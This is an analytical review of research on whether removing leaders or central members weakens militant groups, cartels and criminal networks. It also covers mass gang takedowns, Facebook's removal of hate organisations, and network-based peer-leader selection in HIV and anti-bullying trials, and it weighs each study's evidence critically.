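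Jordan attributes the Shining Path's decline mainly to its weak bureaucracy and the loss of local support. This is compatible with the loss of its leader also weakening the group, because groups without a working bureaucracy should suffer most from losing a leader. In Jordan's theory, groups survive if they have a bureaucracy, support in the community and an ideology that doesn't depend on one person. Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist organisation, had all three and survived 81 targeting incidents.

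Some groups build a bureaucracy because they expect to lose leaders. Tankel's *No Silver Bullets* introduces several reviews of Jordan's book. In one, Craig Whiteside, a researcher on the Islamic State, argues that the killing of Abu Musab al-Zarqawi in 2006 helped the movement Zarqawi led. Zarqawi was a controversial foreigner, and his successor was a little-known Iraqi bureaucrat. The movement then set standard rules for choosing leaders, so that authority came from the position rather than the person. After its leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi died during a US raid in 2019, the movement replaced him with a man whose real name it kept secret.

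Whiteside considers this the clearest example of removing a leader backfiring. The account explains well how the movement became harder to weaken by removing its leaders, but it doesn't establish that Iraqis would have been safer if Zarqawi had lived.

The same review exposes a problem with counting attacks. Jordan's figures, which come from the Global Terrorism Database, list five attacks by the group in 2006. Whiteside had collected 1,104 of the movement's activity reports from that year, and over 90 per cent of them claimed at least one attack. The database relies on news reports, and journalists could not keep up with a civil war. Johnston and Rigterink also use the database to count attacks, so the problem applies to their work too.

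Unreported attacks distort a comparison less if attacks are equally likely to go unreported after a killing and after a failed attempt. Rigterink simulated how biased news reports would have to be to create a false effect. If killing leaders made no difference, journalists would have to report every attack in the six months after a killing, but only about 65 per cent of attacks after a failed attempt, for the gap in reporting to reliably produce even one of the study's three significant monthly increases.

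Jordan's data end in 2016, so they don't cover 2024, when Israel killed Hamas leader Yahya Sinwar and Hassan Nasrallah, who led the Lebanese group Hezbollah. Both men died in wars in which Israel was also killing thousands of fighters and destroying weapons. Even a sharp fall in attacks by either group would be hard to attribute to the loss of its leader.

### Successful and failed attempts

Governments may go after leaders when already winning, so Johnston compared successful attempts with failed ones. The comparison is fair only if success depends on luck, so Johnston checked whether successes and failures took place in similar wars. The countries did not differ clearly in wealth, democracy or the size of their armed forces, and the fighting took place at similar elevations and distances from the capital. The countries where attempts succeeded had somewhat larger populations, but that difference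 could have been due to chance.

Wars were 27 percentage points more likely to end in the year of an attempt to remove a leader if the attempt succeeded, and governments were 32 points more likely to win. Both differences are large, since governments won in only about 5 per cent of the years of war in the data. The estimates changed little when Johnston adjusted for region and the method used.

The evidence on attacks is weaker than the evidence on victory because the result changes so much with the choice of adjustments. In the simplest comparison, insurgents carried out about 24 per cent more attacks in years when an attempt succeeded, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After adjustments for region and method, they carried out 52 per cent fewer. Adjusting for the previous year's attacks as well raises the reduction to 81 per cent.

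Three kinds of bias could remain even in the result on victory:

- **Strength.** An army with good informers, or with control of the countryside, is more likely both to catch a leader and to win the war. Raids and sweeps removed the leader 64 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for bombs, perhaps because a government can only send in soldiers where it is already strong. Adjusting for the method helps, but not for differences between one raid and another.
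- **Timing within the year.** Johnston's list of successful removals includes Velupillai Prabhakaran, the leader of Sri Lanka's Tamil Tigers, who died in 2009 as the army overran the group's last territory. He died because the war was ending, at least as much as the war ended because he died.
- **Harm from failure.** A botched attempt may kill civilians or rally support for the group. Suppose a government has a 20 per cent chance of winning if it does nothing, 30 per cent if it kills the leader and 10 per cent if it misses. The gap between success and failure is 20 points, but killing the leader gained only 10.

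To test whether failed attempts do harm, Johnston added years of war in which nobody tried to remove a leader. Compared with similar years without an attempt, the chance of victory was about 29 percentage points higher after a success and about two points lower after a failure, a drop small enough that it could be due to chance. This suggests that failed attempts do little harm, but the comparison has the original problem that governments did not choose at random when to make an attempt. Johnston acknowledges that these results are more speculative.

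Jordan raises a different objection. A group that survives one attempt may have lost leaders in others, so it can't be treated as a group that was left alone. Finding out whether a government should target leaders at all also requires following groups that it never targeted.

Johnston's findings also differ from Price's and Jordan's on age. Successfully removing a leader raised the chance of victory by 28 percentage points in the first ten years of a war and by 46 points in later years. But the second figure comes from only 27 cases, and an eleven-year-old war is still well short of the twenty-year threshold. A worn-out insurgency may give up when its leader dies, while a group that has lasted for decades may have learned to replace its leaders.

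### Who controls the violence

A militant leader can't carry out every attack personally, and the followers who do may want more violence than the leader does. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one person (the principal) depends on another (the agent) who has different aims. The leader controls followers by giving orders and punishing those who disobey, but both require contact, which makes the leader easier to find. Rigterink explains that a new leader may be less able to keep control, and may be less willing to try after seeing how the last one died.

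In 2015, the political scientists Abrahms and Potter applied this idea to attacks on civilians. Experienced leaders have usually learned that killing civilians reduces public support for a group. Their followers may know less about this, or may gain loot or promotion from an attack. Al-Qaeda's leaders, for example, repeatedly told its branches to kill fewer Muslim civilians, but the branch in Iraq ignored them.

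In 2017, Abrahms and Mierau compared drone strikes that killed militant leaders in the Afghanistan-Pakistan region with strikes that missed, and found that militants attacked civilians more after a killing. They had to treat all the groups in the region as one, which is a weakness because drones killed their targets more often in later years. If violence was also rising for other reasons, the killings would seem to have caused it.

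Rigterink improved on this by following 13 groups separately, month by month, and adjusting for changes over time that affected all of them. News reports described 137 drone strikes in Pakistan as aimed at a named leader. The target was listed as a leader in independent profiles of the groups in only 45 of those strikes, which suggests that news reports tend to overstate the rank of the people whom drones hit. Of these 45 strikes, 15 killed the leader and 30 missed.

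In the six months after a failed attempt to kill a leader, a group carried out an average of seven attacks a month, and violence did not change detectably. After a killing, attacks were 48 per cent higher in the second month than the comparison with failed attempts would predict, 70 per cent higher in the third and 53 per cent higher in the sixth. The estimates for the other months were also positive but could be due to chance. The effect faded after about seven months, and the average increase over fifteen months was 17 per cent.

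Rigterink reports that attacks on civilians rose, as Abrahms and Mierau had found. But almost every attack in the data counts as an attack on civilians (5.06 of the 5.07 attacks that an average group carried out each month), so this rise largely reflects the overall increase. Attacks on private targets, a narrower category, rose by about 48 per cent in the third month and 49 per cent in the sixth, while attacks on military targets rose by about 72 and 70 per cent. The study therefore shows an increase in several kinds of violence, but no clear shift towards civilians.

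Other results better support the idea that leaders lost control. Groups carried out more unclaimed attacks, as one would expect if their leaders wanted to disown those attacks. Fighting among militants increased, and new groups linked to the old ones were more likely to appear. But claimed attacks also increased, which fits a different explanation, that groups were taking revenge or showing that they could still fight. Jordan gives an earlier example from Israel, where four bus bombings killed more than fifty people after the assassination of Yahya Ayyash, Hamas's chief bomb maker.

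Rigterink's main result also depends on which attacks count as al-Qaeda's. The central organisation carried out only 30 attacks in the period, while its branch in the Arabian Peninsula carried out 907 and its branch in Iraq 637. If only the central organisation and its Indian branch count, the increase disappears. Rigterink includes the other branches because al-Qaeda's leaders in Pakistan tried to control them and some of the branches' leaders spent time there. The increase also remained after adjusting for regional trends. Still, only six of the 15 killings were of al-Qaeda leaders, and the wars in Iraq and Yemen could have raised the number of attacks.

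Other researchers have found that drone strikes reduced violence in Pakistan's tribal areas, where nearly all the strikes took place. This need not contradict Rigterink's finding that attacks increased, because the increase came mainly from outside Pakistan and Afghanistan. A study that counted attacks only near the strikes would have missed it, much as counting homicides only near an arrest would miss deaths elsewhere in a Mexican cartel's territory.

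Removing a leader can also remove someone who could have made peace. Hakimullah Mehsud, who led the Pakistani Taliban, was reportedly ready for talks with the government when a drone strike killed him. The group split over whether to hold the talks, and its attacks increased sharply. We can't tell from this case whether the talks would have succeeded, but a government that wants a negotiated settlement needs a leader whose followers will abide by it.

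### Groups with allies

Militant groups form alliances, as Mexican cartels do. On a map of these alliances, each node is a whole group, not a person, so killing a leader does not remove a node. But the group's ties may affect what happens to it afterward.

In Price's data, groups with allies were up to 52 per cent less likely to end in a given year than groups without them. Allies can share money, information and fighters, and if they operate in the same country, they divide the attention of its police and army. Groups with rivals were also 39 per cent less likely to end. Price suggests that competition may force groups to adapt, or that a rival may distract the state.

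Strong groups may attract allies more easily, so these figures don't show that alliances protect a group that has lost its leader. The figures also record only whether a group had any allies. A group at the centre of a large web of alliances counts the same as one at the edge with a single partner, although the loss of the central group's leader might affect many more organisations.

There is some evidence of such effects, but it is mixed. Rigterink found that attacks by a group's affiliates also increased after a drone killed its leader. According to Whiteside's review in Tankel's collection, none of the Islamic State's branches in other countries renounced their allegiance after Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi died. A map of the people in the central group would not show what either set of allies was likely to do.

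### Are militants easier to decapitate than cartels?

Price thinks that removing leaders weakens terrorist groups more than cartels. Both are violent and secretive, but a terrorist group needs a leader who can persuade people to risk their lives for a cause, and few successors can. A cartel can attract successors with money.

The drug trade also differs from militancy in that buyers keep paying after a trafficker dies, so whoever takes over can expect an income. Militant groups sell nothing comparable, so successors have a smaller prize to fight over and, in the contest model, less reason to spend on fighting. A militant group also depends on people believing in its cause, and a leader's death may weaken that belief or make the leader a martyr.

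The distinction isn't clear, though. Jordan points out that terrorist groups can also pay their members, and that Price never clearly defines a values-based group. If every terrorist group counts as values-based, the theory can't explain why some collapse and others survive. Militants also fight over succession, as when a power struggle among three leaders split the Pakistani Taliban in 2009.

Studies comparing killing with capture also have mixed results. In Mexico, more violence followed killings of cartel leaders than arrests. Johnston finds that killing an insurgent leader raised the chance of government victory by about 37 percentage points, while capturing one raised it by 7, which was not statistically significant. Price finds no clear difference between killing and capture in how soon a group ends. A killing could both provoke more violence and make government victory more likely,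 so these results don't show that militants and cartels respond in opposite ways.

Part of the contrast between terrorist groups and drug cartels comes from judging them by different standards. Price treats the killing of the Colombian trafficker Pablo Escobar in 1993 as a failure because the cocaine industry carried on without him. But Escobar's organisation, the Medellín cartel, soon fell apart. Price judges terrorist groups by whether the group itself survived, and by that standard killing Escobar was a success.

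The main studies of militant groups cannot show whether removing leaders reduced total deaths, because none of them counts every killing. Price counts no deaths, and Rigterink counts the attacks of 13 groups. Johnston counts the people killed in insurgents' attacks, including soldiers and civilians, but not those killed in the government's own operations. The best studies of Mexico, by contrast, count every homicide, whoever committed it.

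## How do networks rebuild, and what does the map miss?

A militant group with rules for choosing a successor can survive the loss of its leader. People further down an organisation also replace one another, usually without rules. Most dismantling algorithms don't account for these replacements.

In the network of nine people, arresting X, the only link between the As and the Bs, cuts the largest connected component to four. If A2 then contacts B2, that one new tie raises it to eight, which is everyone still free. The arrest has even brought the two groups closer together, because the average distance between an A and a B was 3.5 steps when messages had to pass through X and is now 2.5.

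Members can adapt in other ways too. One of them may take over X's job of dividing the money. They may also all stop phoning one another for a few months, which would look much like the group falling apart in the phone records.

### Finding a replacement

Replacements often come from nearby in the network. Criminal ties tend to grow out of existing ones such as kinship, as Cavallaro and colleagues note, so someone who loses a partner may already have a cousin who could fill the role. Replacements can also come from outside the group. *From Data to Disruption* describes criminal groups as parts of much larger criminal networks, which help them survive disruption.

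In 2014, Paul Duijn, Victor Kashirin and Peter Sloot simulated replacement in a Dutch cannabis network. When they removed someone, that person's contacts looked for a substitute through their own social ties. Depending on the version of the simulation, the contacts favoured candidates with many ties, favoured those who were socially close, or chose at random. Van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees (2025) write in *The Paradox of Intervention* that the results implied members were on average fewer steps apart after an intervention. They add that this is expected, because the replacement rules tend to connect people who used to be far apart. The simulation can therefore show what replacement would do to a network, but not how often real cannabis growers find a substitute.

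Allowing for replacement doesn't necessarily change which removals break up a network fastest. In *Criminal network vulnerabilities and adaptations* (2017), David Bright and colleagues tested five ways of choosing targets against random removal, both with and without adaptation. Three used people's positions in the network, and two picked people who had money or the chemicals needed to make drugs. With adaptation, people who had the right skills filled gaps in the supply chain. Removing people by betweenness disrupted the network in the fewest steps.

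### Buyers who switch dealers

*The responsiveness of criminal networks to intentional attacks* (Duxbury and Haynie, 2020) uses records from a working drug market, the website Silk Road 3.1, whereas most criminal network data come from groups the police have already caught. Anonymous buyers on the site ordered drugs for delivery by post and rated the vendors. The data cover the market's first 14 months, in which 7,126 buyers made 16,847 purchases from 169 vendors. A tie joins a buyer to each vendor they bought from.

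This market looks fragile on a fixed map. Deleting ten vendors leaves a fifth of the buyers with no ties, and deleting 35 per cent of vendors breaks up the network completely.

Duxbury and Haynie then used the real purchases to estimate how buyers choose vendors, and found that reputation mattered. Next, they simulated how buyers following the same rules would respond to each of three kinds of attack. They ran each attack 100 times at each of four strengths (20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent). The table shows the results at the lowest strength.

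| Attack | What changed | Effect on purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | The best-connected 20 per cent of vendors disappeared | No clear change |
| Weak-link | The least-connected 20 per cent of buyers disappeared | −13.2% |
| Signal | Vendors' sales ratings fell by 20 per cent | −13.1% |

Losing the biggest vendors had little effect on total purchases because buyers could buy from others, but the next level of targeted attack, which removed 40 per cent of vendors, cut purchases sharply. Duxbury and Haynie conclude that weak-link attacks reduce crime most on average, but this is hard to reconcile with their finding that targeted attacks reduced purchases more at the higher levels of attack. Some of the weak-link effect is automatic, since a deleted buyer can't buy anything.

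After an attack, the simulated buyers adapted by making fewer purchases and sticking to vendors with good reputations. This was a sensible precaution for each buyer, but it concentrated trade on a few vendors, which left the market more exposed to the next attack.

Switching dealers is unusually easy on a website that lists every vendor with a rating, but the harbour crew in the smuggling ring has no such list of brokers. The study also uses data on real purchases but not on real attacks, so the buyers' responses are simulated.

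### Choosing crime and choosing ties

Van Elteren and colleagues built a model in which people choose both whether to commit crimes and whom to associate with. They started from Dutch National Police intelligence from surveillance, wiretaps, witnesses and informants. The paper dates the data to 2006 to 2023 in one place and 2009 to 2023 in another. Most of the people had no recorded role, and leaving them out reduced the data from 8,995 entries to 603. The final network has 295 people and 603 ties. Traders were the most common of the 20 roles, and people mostly dealt with others whose roles differed from theirs.

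In the model, crime pays only when a crew has someone in every role it needs. A person who takes part in crime receives

payoff = b × (possible crews in which everyone takes part) − c × (all possible crews)

The possible crews are those the person could form with their contacts and their contacts' contacts. The benefit b comes only from crews whose members are all willing, while the cost c, which represents visibility to the police, applies to every possible crew. Someone who stays out of crime receives zero.

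Suppose b is 1, c is 0.11 and a person could join ten crews. If six of those crews have only willing members, the payoff from crime is 6 − 1.1 = 4.9. If just one does, the payoff is 1 − 1.1 = −0.1, and the person does slightly better by staying out.

People do not always pick the better option. The chance that someone makes a change is

1 / (1 + e^(−gain/ε))

where ε, the decision error, measures how unreliable their choices are. For a gain of 4.9, the chance is 99 per cent if ε is 1 and 61 per cent if ε is 11. The same formula decides whether a person adds or drops a tie.

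Van Elteren and colleagues adjusted ε and c/b until the simulated networks resembled the police map. The best fit had ε = 11 and c/b = 0.11. At these values, the downsides of crime were small relative to its rewards, and a person with only ten possible crews would choose little better than at random. The simulated networks matched the real one well on degree and betweenness but were nearly twice as dense.

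The University of Amsterdam's press release *Could police crackdowns actually help criminal networks* (2025) says the model reproduced how the real network changed under pressure. But van Elteren and colleagues describe calibrating it with a single fixed map of who knew whom. A model can match that map and still be wrong about what those people do after an arrest.

The researchers then simulated three interventions:

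- **Arrest** cut all of a person's ties.
- **Cooperation** turned a person into an informant, who gave up crime but kept the same ties.
- **Reintegration**, meant to represent social programmes, gave a person new ties to random others without changing whether that person took part in crime.

The interventions targeted people at random, by centrality, or by how much their roles differed from their contacts' roles, and each was repeated up to 20 times. Afterwards, people could form new ties only with their contacts' contacts, on the assumption that police action makes criminals more cautious.

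Many of the simulated networks returned to their earlier state, especially after random arrests or reintegration. Arresting people with high betweenness was among the most effective ways to reduce crime, but the drops in crime and in the density of ties were temporary. Arrests based on people's roles raised crime in some runs and lowered it in others. The results on informants are unclear, because the paper recommends choosing the best-connected people in one sentence and choosing at random in another.

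In some runs, crime rose while the number of ties fell. Van Elteren and colleagues call this "criminal opacity amplification", because a network with fewer ties is harder for the police to see. A police force that judged its work by how far a network had broken up would mistake this result for success.

However, the model's design helps produce this pattern. People who stay out of crime neither gain nor lose from ties, so they add and drop them at random and end up tied to about half the population, or about 147 contacts each in a network of 295 people. People who turn to crime are penalized for being visible, and at the calibrated settings they keep far fewer ties. So when crime rises in the model, ties tend to fall, whether or not real criminals behave this way.

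The researchers also measured the largest departure from the earlier level of crime, in either direction, however brief. If 60 per cent of people took part in crime before an arrest, and the share briefly reached 80 per cent before settling at 58 per cent, the recorded effect would be an increase of 20 points. This is a reasonable way to look for dangerous spikes, but a poor way to measure lasting effects. "Crime" in the model means taking part, so a rise does not mean more deaths.

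The finding on reintegration needs similar care. According to the journal abstract of *The paradox of intervention* (2025), giving a person more ties can unintentionally boost criminal coordination. But staying in crime and meeting random members of the same network is very different from getting a job through a social programme.

### After real arrests

Van Elteren and colleagues offer Operation Venetic as a real example of quick recovery. In 2020, police in France, Britain and the Netherlands made more than 800 arrests after infiltrating an encrypted communication platform. As evidence that the drug trade recovered, the researchers cite large seizures afterwards, including 4,178 kilograms of cocaine intercepted in Rotterdam in 2021. But seizures are a poor measure of recovery, because they can rise either when smugglers ship more drugs or when police get better at finding them. The police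 might have used messages from the platform to find more drugs.

Records from an Italian investigation called Operation Cicala show in more detail how a network adapts. The police were monitoring a group that brought cocaine and hashish into Italy through Spain. In June 2009 they arrested one of its key traffickers, then kept listening to the others for another year. *The Game is the Game* (Catlin, Berlusconi and Lloyd, 2025) uses records of 1,344 calls and meetings among 128 people to track how each person's importance changed.

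Sixteen people remained important for most of the investigation. The arrested man's wife and two sons became less prominent. The nephew of another leading trafficker began arranging purchases and sales with two of the main traffickers. A man who had started as a buyer began supplying hashish when the group branched out from cocaine. New buyers also joined to help finance shipments.

Replacement, new ties and changes of role therefore happen outside simulations too. But the group never fully recovered. A series of drug seizures made it harder to organise new shipments, and the police arrested most of the members in July 2010. The seizures also make it impossible to tell how many of the changes were due to the 2009 arrest. And because traffickers often avoid the phone after an arrest, some of the people who seemed to withdraw may still have been active.

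### Missing people and missing ties

Suppose A3 and B3 are cousins who talk only at family dinners, where the police aren't listening. The police map shows no tie between them, so the police expect that arresting X will split the network in two. But the cousins' tie keeps the remaining eight people connected. If the police later overhear the cousins arranging a delivery, they may conclude that the network has rebuilt itself, when they have only discovered an old tie.

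If X is the one missing from the records, the map shows two unrelated groups, and no formula can pick out the broker.

*On the robustness of centrality measures under conditions of imperfect data*, by Borgatti, Carley and Krackhardt (2006), measured how much such gaps matter. The researchers generated random networks, added or deleted people or ties at random, and recalculated the rankings. Accuracy declined smoothly as errors increased. According to an early summary of the results, an analyst missing 5 per cent of the data can expect about three wrong names in a list of the ten most central people, and one missing 10 per cent can expect almost half the names to be wrong.

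Data on real criminal networks is also incomplete. Yeung, Di Clemente and Lambiotte (2025), in *Garbage in Garbage out*, used maps of a London youth gang, the 'Ndrangheta (a mafia from southern Italy), a New York cocaine ring and the group behind the Madrid train bombings. They treated each map as complete, hid some of the people at random, and tested how well various ranking methods could still break up the network. They scored each method by averaging the largest connected component's share of the network over the whole series of removals, so a lower score means faster disruption.

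For the 'Ndrangheta map, the average score was 0.33 with complete data. Each tenth of the people missing added about 0.07, so a fifth missing would raise the score to about 0.47. Yeung and colleagues conclude that a gap of this size can severely weaken even the leading methods. Wrong ties did much less damage, and when each affected person had only one, the rankings worked almost as well as before.

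Part of this difference arises because a person with a wrongly recorded tie is still on the list of possible targets, while a person missing from the map is not, so even an algorithm that ranks everyone else perfectly can't lead the police to them.

### Maps of police attention

Both of those tests hid people at random, but the gaps in police records are not random. *In the Shadow of Silence* (Januar, Gallagher and Koskinen, 2025) explains that information about a covert network passes through several filters before it reaches an analyst. Police choose whom to watch, courts decide what goes into a judgment, and journalists choose what to report. Some members end up in a "spotlight", with far more of their ties recorded than other members'. Investigators may also interpret ambiguous evidence to fit what they already believe about a suspect.

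The resulting differences can be large. In *The Complexity of Crime Network Data*, Rostami and Mondani (2015) compared three police sources on the 31 current and former members of a Stockholm street gang: a surveillance register, records of people suspected of committing crimes together, and an intelligence assessment of the gang's hierarchy. The surveillance register produced a map of 234 people, including associates outside the gang. The records of suspected joint crimes produced a map of 311, but only 64 people appeared on both.

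Members' importance scores were only weakly correlated between the two maps, at 0.27 for degree and 0.25 for betweenness, where 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no relationship. One of the gang's leaders ranked first on both measures in the joint-crime records but had no ties in the surveillance register. In the combined map, he ranked seventh on degree and tenth on betweenness.

Rostami and Mondani think the surveillance map reflected police operations more than the gang's structure. They trust the joint-crime records more, though these leave out undetected crimes and may include innocent suspects.

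Catlin and colleagues are more optimistic about centrality, citing research that suggests gaps in criminal records mostly affect people at the edge of a network. That would leave the top centrality rankings fairly reliable. This may be true when the police watch a group closely for years, but in Stockholm a leader was missing from one map.

### Leaders who keep their distance

Some people deliberately make themselves hard to see. Members of a criminal group need contact to get things done, but the police might record any call or meeting. Researchers call this the trade-off between security and efficiency. A leader who works through a few trusted people is harder to find than one who deals with everyone directly, but slower to respond to problems.

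In the network of nine, suppose A1 runs the A group and has always met X in person, but now sends A2 instead. A1's degree falls from 4 to 3 and betweenness from 15 to zero, while A2 takes over A1's old scores. A2 now looks more important on the map, so police might arrest A2, who only carries messages, while A1 still gives the orders.

Something similar appears in the Sicilian Mafia data used in several dismantling studies. In *Human and social capital strategies for Mafia network disruption*, Ficara, Curreri and colleagues (2022) worked out the role of most people on the two maps. The map of meetings includes four bosses, and the map of phone calls includes none. An algorithm given only the phone calls could not have selected a boss.

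Groups settle this trade-off differently at different times. Research summarised by Catlin and colleagues suggests that terrorist networks become more tightly connected as they move from planning an attack to carrying it out, while drug networks tend to become more decentralised, especially when the police target them. A map made at one stage can therefore be out of date by the next.

Hiding leaders can also make a network harder to break up. Yeung and colleagues rearranged ties in ways intended to make leaders less conspicuous, then tried to break up the altered networks. The changes made the New York and Madrid networks, which had depended heavily on a few people, more resistant to removals, but did little for the London gang and the 'Ndrangheta, which were already decentralised.

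### Skills that ties do not show

Centrality depends only on people's ties, so it leaves out their skills. A3's betweenness is zero even if A3 is the only one of the nine who can forge customs papers. Removing A3 leaves the other eight connected, which looks like a failure on the map, but the smuggling may stop until the group finds another forger.

A group can probably replace one of its many traders more easily than its only electrician. In the Dutch data, the role of trader is too common to distinguish one person from another, while a rarer role such as electrician is much more informative.

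In Cicala, a courier with a betweenness of zero drove the truck in an attempt to bring more than five kilograms of cocaine from Spain to Italy. Two brothers with only four contacts each helped finance drug purchases. Rank is not a reliable guide to importance either. Of the 16 people who stayed important throughout the investigation, only four had high status in the group. The other 12 were in the middle ranks and organised everyday work.

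Ficara and colleagues removed people from the Mafia maps in several orders, some based on centrality and others on role. Removal by centrality broke up the networks in the fewest steps, although removing the *caporegimes*, who lead crews of soldiers, also looked promising. But the researchers measured only connections, so they could not tell how much work would stop if a group lost someone with a rare skill.

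### Rankings that go out of date

Even an accurate ranking may not last. In 2007, Swedish police ranked two men at the top of the Stockholm gang. By 2010 the other members had expelled both, and three men from the second level had taken over. One of the expelled leaders was the gang's founder. The police believed he was in control, but the joint-crime records up to 2007 show only two ties between him and other members, which in this case was a better warning sign than the official assessment.

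Most studies of criminal networks combine everything the police collected into one map. For Cicala, that would mean mixing calls from before and after the 2009 arrest, so the arrested trafficker could rank alongside people who became important only after he had gone.

Catlin and colleagues instead ranked people within a 100-day window that moved forward a week at a time, using a version of Katz centrality that accounts for the order of calls and meetings. This measure showed people's rise and fall sooner than degree did. The groups' average betweenness stayed fairly stable throughout, so an analyst relying on it could have missed much of the reorganisation.

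A shorter window might reveal changes sooner, but the ranking would be based on fewer calls and meetings. Even in this closely watched group, the records contain no communication on 185 of the 612 days.

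## When has acting on central people worked, and what works instead?

Acting on a network's key people does not always backfire. Price found that terrorist groups ended sooner after losing a leader, and Johnston found that governments won more of their wars after the enemy lost one. There is also good evidence from New York's public housing and from Facebook that removing many members of a group at once, instead of only its leader, can work.

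### Arresting a whole gang

In June 2014, hundreds of police officers raided two neighbouring public-housing complexes in Harlem and arrested 103 people, many from feuding gangs. The New York Police Department has carried out hundreds of smaller raids like this, known as gang takedowns. Prosecutors charge a gang's main figures with serious crimes and others with conspiracy. Building a case can take years. The police spent nearly three years on wiretaps, hidden cameras and undercover purchases before 48 members of a West Harlem drug gang were indicted in 2021.

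Chalfin, LaForest and Kaplan (2021), in *Can Precision Policing Reduce Gun Violence?*, studied 73 public-housing communities that had at least one of these raids. Before the raids, recent crime trends there resembled those in other large public-housing communities. Afterwards, shootings and homicides fell by about a third, and the improvement lasted at least 18 months before fading. Chalfin (2022), in *How a focused approach to policing made New York safer*, adds that robberies and thefts did not fall, which is what one would expect if gangs commit a smaller share of them. The police did not make more arrests in these communities after the raids, and arrests for minor offences such as drug possession may have fallen.

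The similar trends matter because the police choose gangs for their violence, and an unusually violent gang might have calmed down anyway. The long investigations also reduce this concern, since a raid that takes three years to prepare is unlikely to be a response to last month's shootings. But the police have not published how they choose gangs, so they may have known something about the timing that isn't in the crime figures.

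The results probably differ from Mexico's partly because a takedown removes the leader, the deputies and many of the gunmen on the same morning, leaving fewer people to fight over the succession. The Harlem raid also hit both sides of a feud, so neither could exploit the other's losses. A third gang could still have moved in, as rivals of the 22 Boys did in Chicago, but the fall in shootings suggests that this did not usually happen.

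Takedowns can do harm that a count of shootings leaves out. Chalfin acknowledges that nobody knows their long-term effect on the people arrested, and that prison can tie people more closely to gangs. The raids have also caught people with weak ties to a gang or none. The Marshall Project's *Why New York’s ‘Precision Policing’ Raises Civil Rights Concerns* (2026) reports experts' warnings that some of the department's tactics are far from precise.

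### Removing hate organisations from Facebook

Thomas and Wahedi (2023), in *Disrupting hate*, studied six occasions on which Facebook removed several hundred core members of a banned hate organisation at once. They expected this to work better than removing a few people, because anyone who returned with a new account would have no old contacts left to help rebuild the network.

Thomas and Wahedi measured the effect on each organisation's audience, meaning people who had recently interacted with the removed members or seen more than four of their posts. The sample had 26,359 people. Facebook acted against each organisation when its investigators had enough evidence, so the removals happened on different dates. This let Thomas and Wahedi compare audiences that had just lost an organisation with audiences that had not yet lost theirs. A second comparison added Facebook users with similar interests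 who had not been viewing the same content.

Before the removals, the audiences saw an average of 4.9 pieces of hateful content a day. Afterwards they saw almost half a piece less, or about 10 per cent, and they also saw less hateful content from people whom Facebook had not removed. They wrote slightly less hateful content themselves, but they posted less of everything, so the hateful share of their posts did not change.

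By contrast, the people who had seen the most of the organisations' content at first viewed and produced more hateful content after the removals. Within two months, they were doing less of both than they would have without the removals. A study of this group that ended after a few weeks would have shown a backfire.

Thomas and Wahedi both worked for Meta, Facebook's owner, and their data cover only Facebook. They argue that if the organisations had kept reaching their audiences elsewhere, those audiences would have kept producing as much hate on Facebook. This argument is reasonable but indirect. People do move between platforms. When Parler, a fringe social network, went offline for several weeks after the US Capitol riot of January 2021, rivals such as Gab and Rumble gained users. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users’ activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi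 and colleagues, 2023) found that total activity on fringe platforms rose during those weeks. But every Parler user had a reason to move because the whole platform was offline, whereas the audiences of the organisations Facebook removed could keep using Facebook.

Thomas and Wahedi also caution that cartels may relate to their online audiences differently than hate organisations do. Removing a hate organisation from Facebook does not leave a smuggling route for rivals to fight over, and the study measured posts rather than violence.

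### Peer leaders for HIV prevention

Well-placed people can also be recruited. Recruiting them leaves no vacancy for others to fight over, and recruiting the wrong person does much less harm than arresting the wrong person.

*Clinical trial of an AI-augmented intervention for HIV prevention in youth* (Wilder, Onasch-Vera and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial with 713 homeless young people at three drop-in centres in a large US city. About 15 per cent of participants in the intervention groups trained as peer leaders, who encouraged their friends to use condoms and take HIV tests. Public health workers usually choose the people with the most friends (the highest degree) as peer leaders. But these people may share the same friends, so the researchers built an AI system called CHANGE to choose a set of peer leaders who would reach more people together.

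CHANGE assumes that each informed person passes the message to each friend with probability p. Nobody knew p, so the system looks for a set of peer leaders S that does well whatever p turns out to be:

choose S to maximise the lowest value, over all p, of f(S, p) / OPT(p)

f(S, p) is the expected number of people that set S reaches, and OPT(p) is the expected number that the best possible set would reach if p were known. Suppose the best set would reach 20 people if news spreads slowly and 60 if it spreads quickly. One candidate set would reach 20 people in the slow case and 30 in the fast case, which is 100 and 50 per cent of the best possible. Another would reach 15 and 54, which is 75 and 90 per cent. CHANGE selects the second set because its worst result is 75 per cent instead of 50. The system also allows for the chance that half of the people invited won't turn up.

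The researchers tried three approaches at each centre, at least six months apart and with different participants. In one, CHANGE chose the peer leaders after interviews with about a fifth of the participants. In another, the researchers mapped the whole network and chose the people with the highest degree as peer leaders. The third approach used no peer leaders.

The table shows the change in the odds of having had sex without a condom in the previous month, compared with the group that had no peer leaders. Margins of error are in brackets.

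| Who chose the peer leaders | Anal sex without a condom | Vaginal sex without a condom |
|---|---|---|
| CHANGE | −31% (−51 to −2) | −22% (−43 to +4) |
| Highest degree | −20% (−45 to +17) | −12% (−38 to +23) |

The results reported by Wilder and colleagues do not establish their conclusion that CHANGE was substantially more effective than choosing by degree. Only CHANGE had a statistically significant effect, but the margins of error for the two methods overlap almost entirely, and the researchers report no direct test comparing them. The study also had just three groups of young people per approach, relied on participants' self-reports, and lost a quarter of participants before either follow-up survey.

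The trial is still useful because it measured behaviour, not just how many people the message should reach in theory. It gives reasonable evidence that peer leaders chosen by CHANGE reduced risky sex. But no group had randomly chosen peer leaders, so the trial can't show whether mapping the network was worth the effort.

### Students against conflict

*Changing Climates of Conflict* (Paluck, Shepherd and Aronow, 2020) describes an experiment that tested the value of network position more directly. The researchers asked 24,191 students at 56 New Jersey middle schools whom they spent time with, then randomly chose 28 of the schools for a programme in which selected students took a public stand against bullying and other conflict.

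The researchers also invited students at random, an average of 26 per school, from a larger pool that represented each grade and gender. Some were "social referents", in the top tenth of their school for how many classmates named them. The random draw gave some schools more invited referents than others, so the researchers could test whether well-connected students made the programme more effective.

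Princeton University's *Students with influence over peers reduce school bullying by 30 percent* (2016) announced that reports of conflict had fallen by 30 per cent, and had fallen most where more of the invited students were influential. In *Correction*, Paluck and colleagues (2018) lowered the estimate to 25 per cent and noted that the overall effect was not statistically significant.

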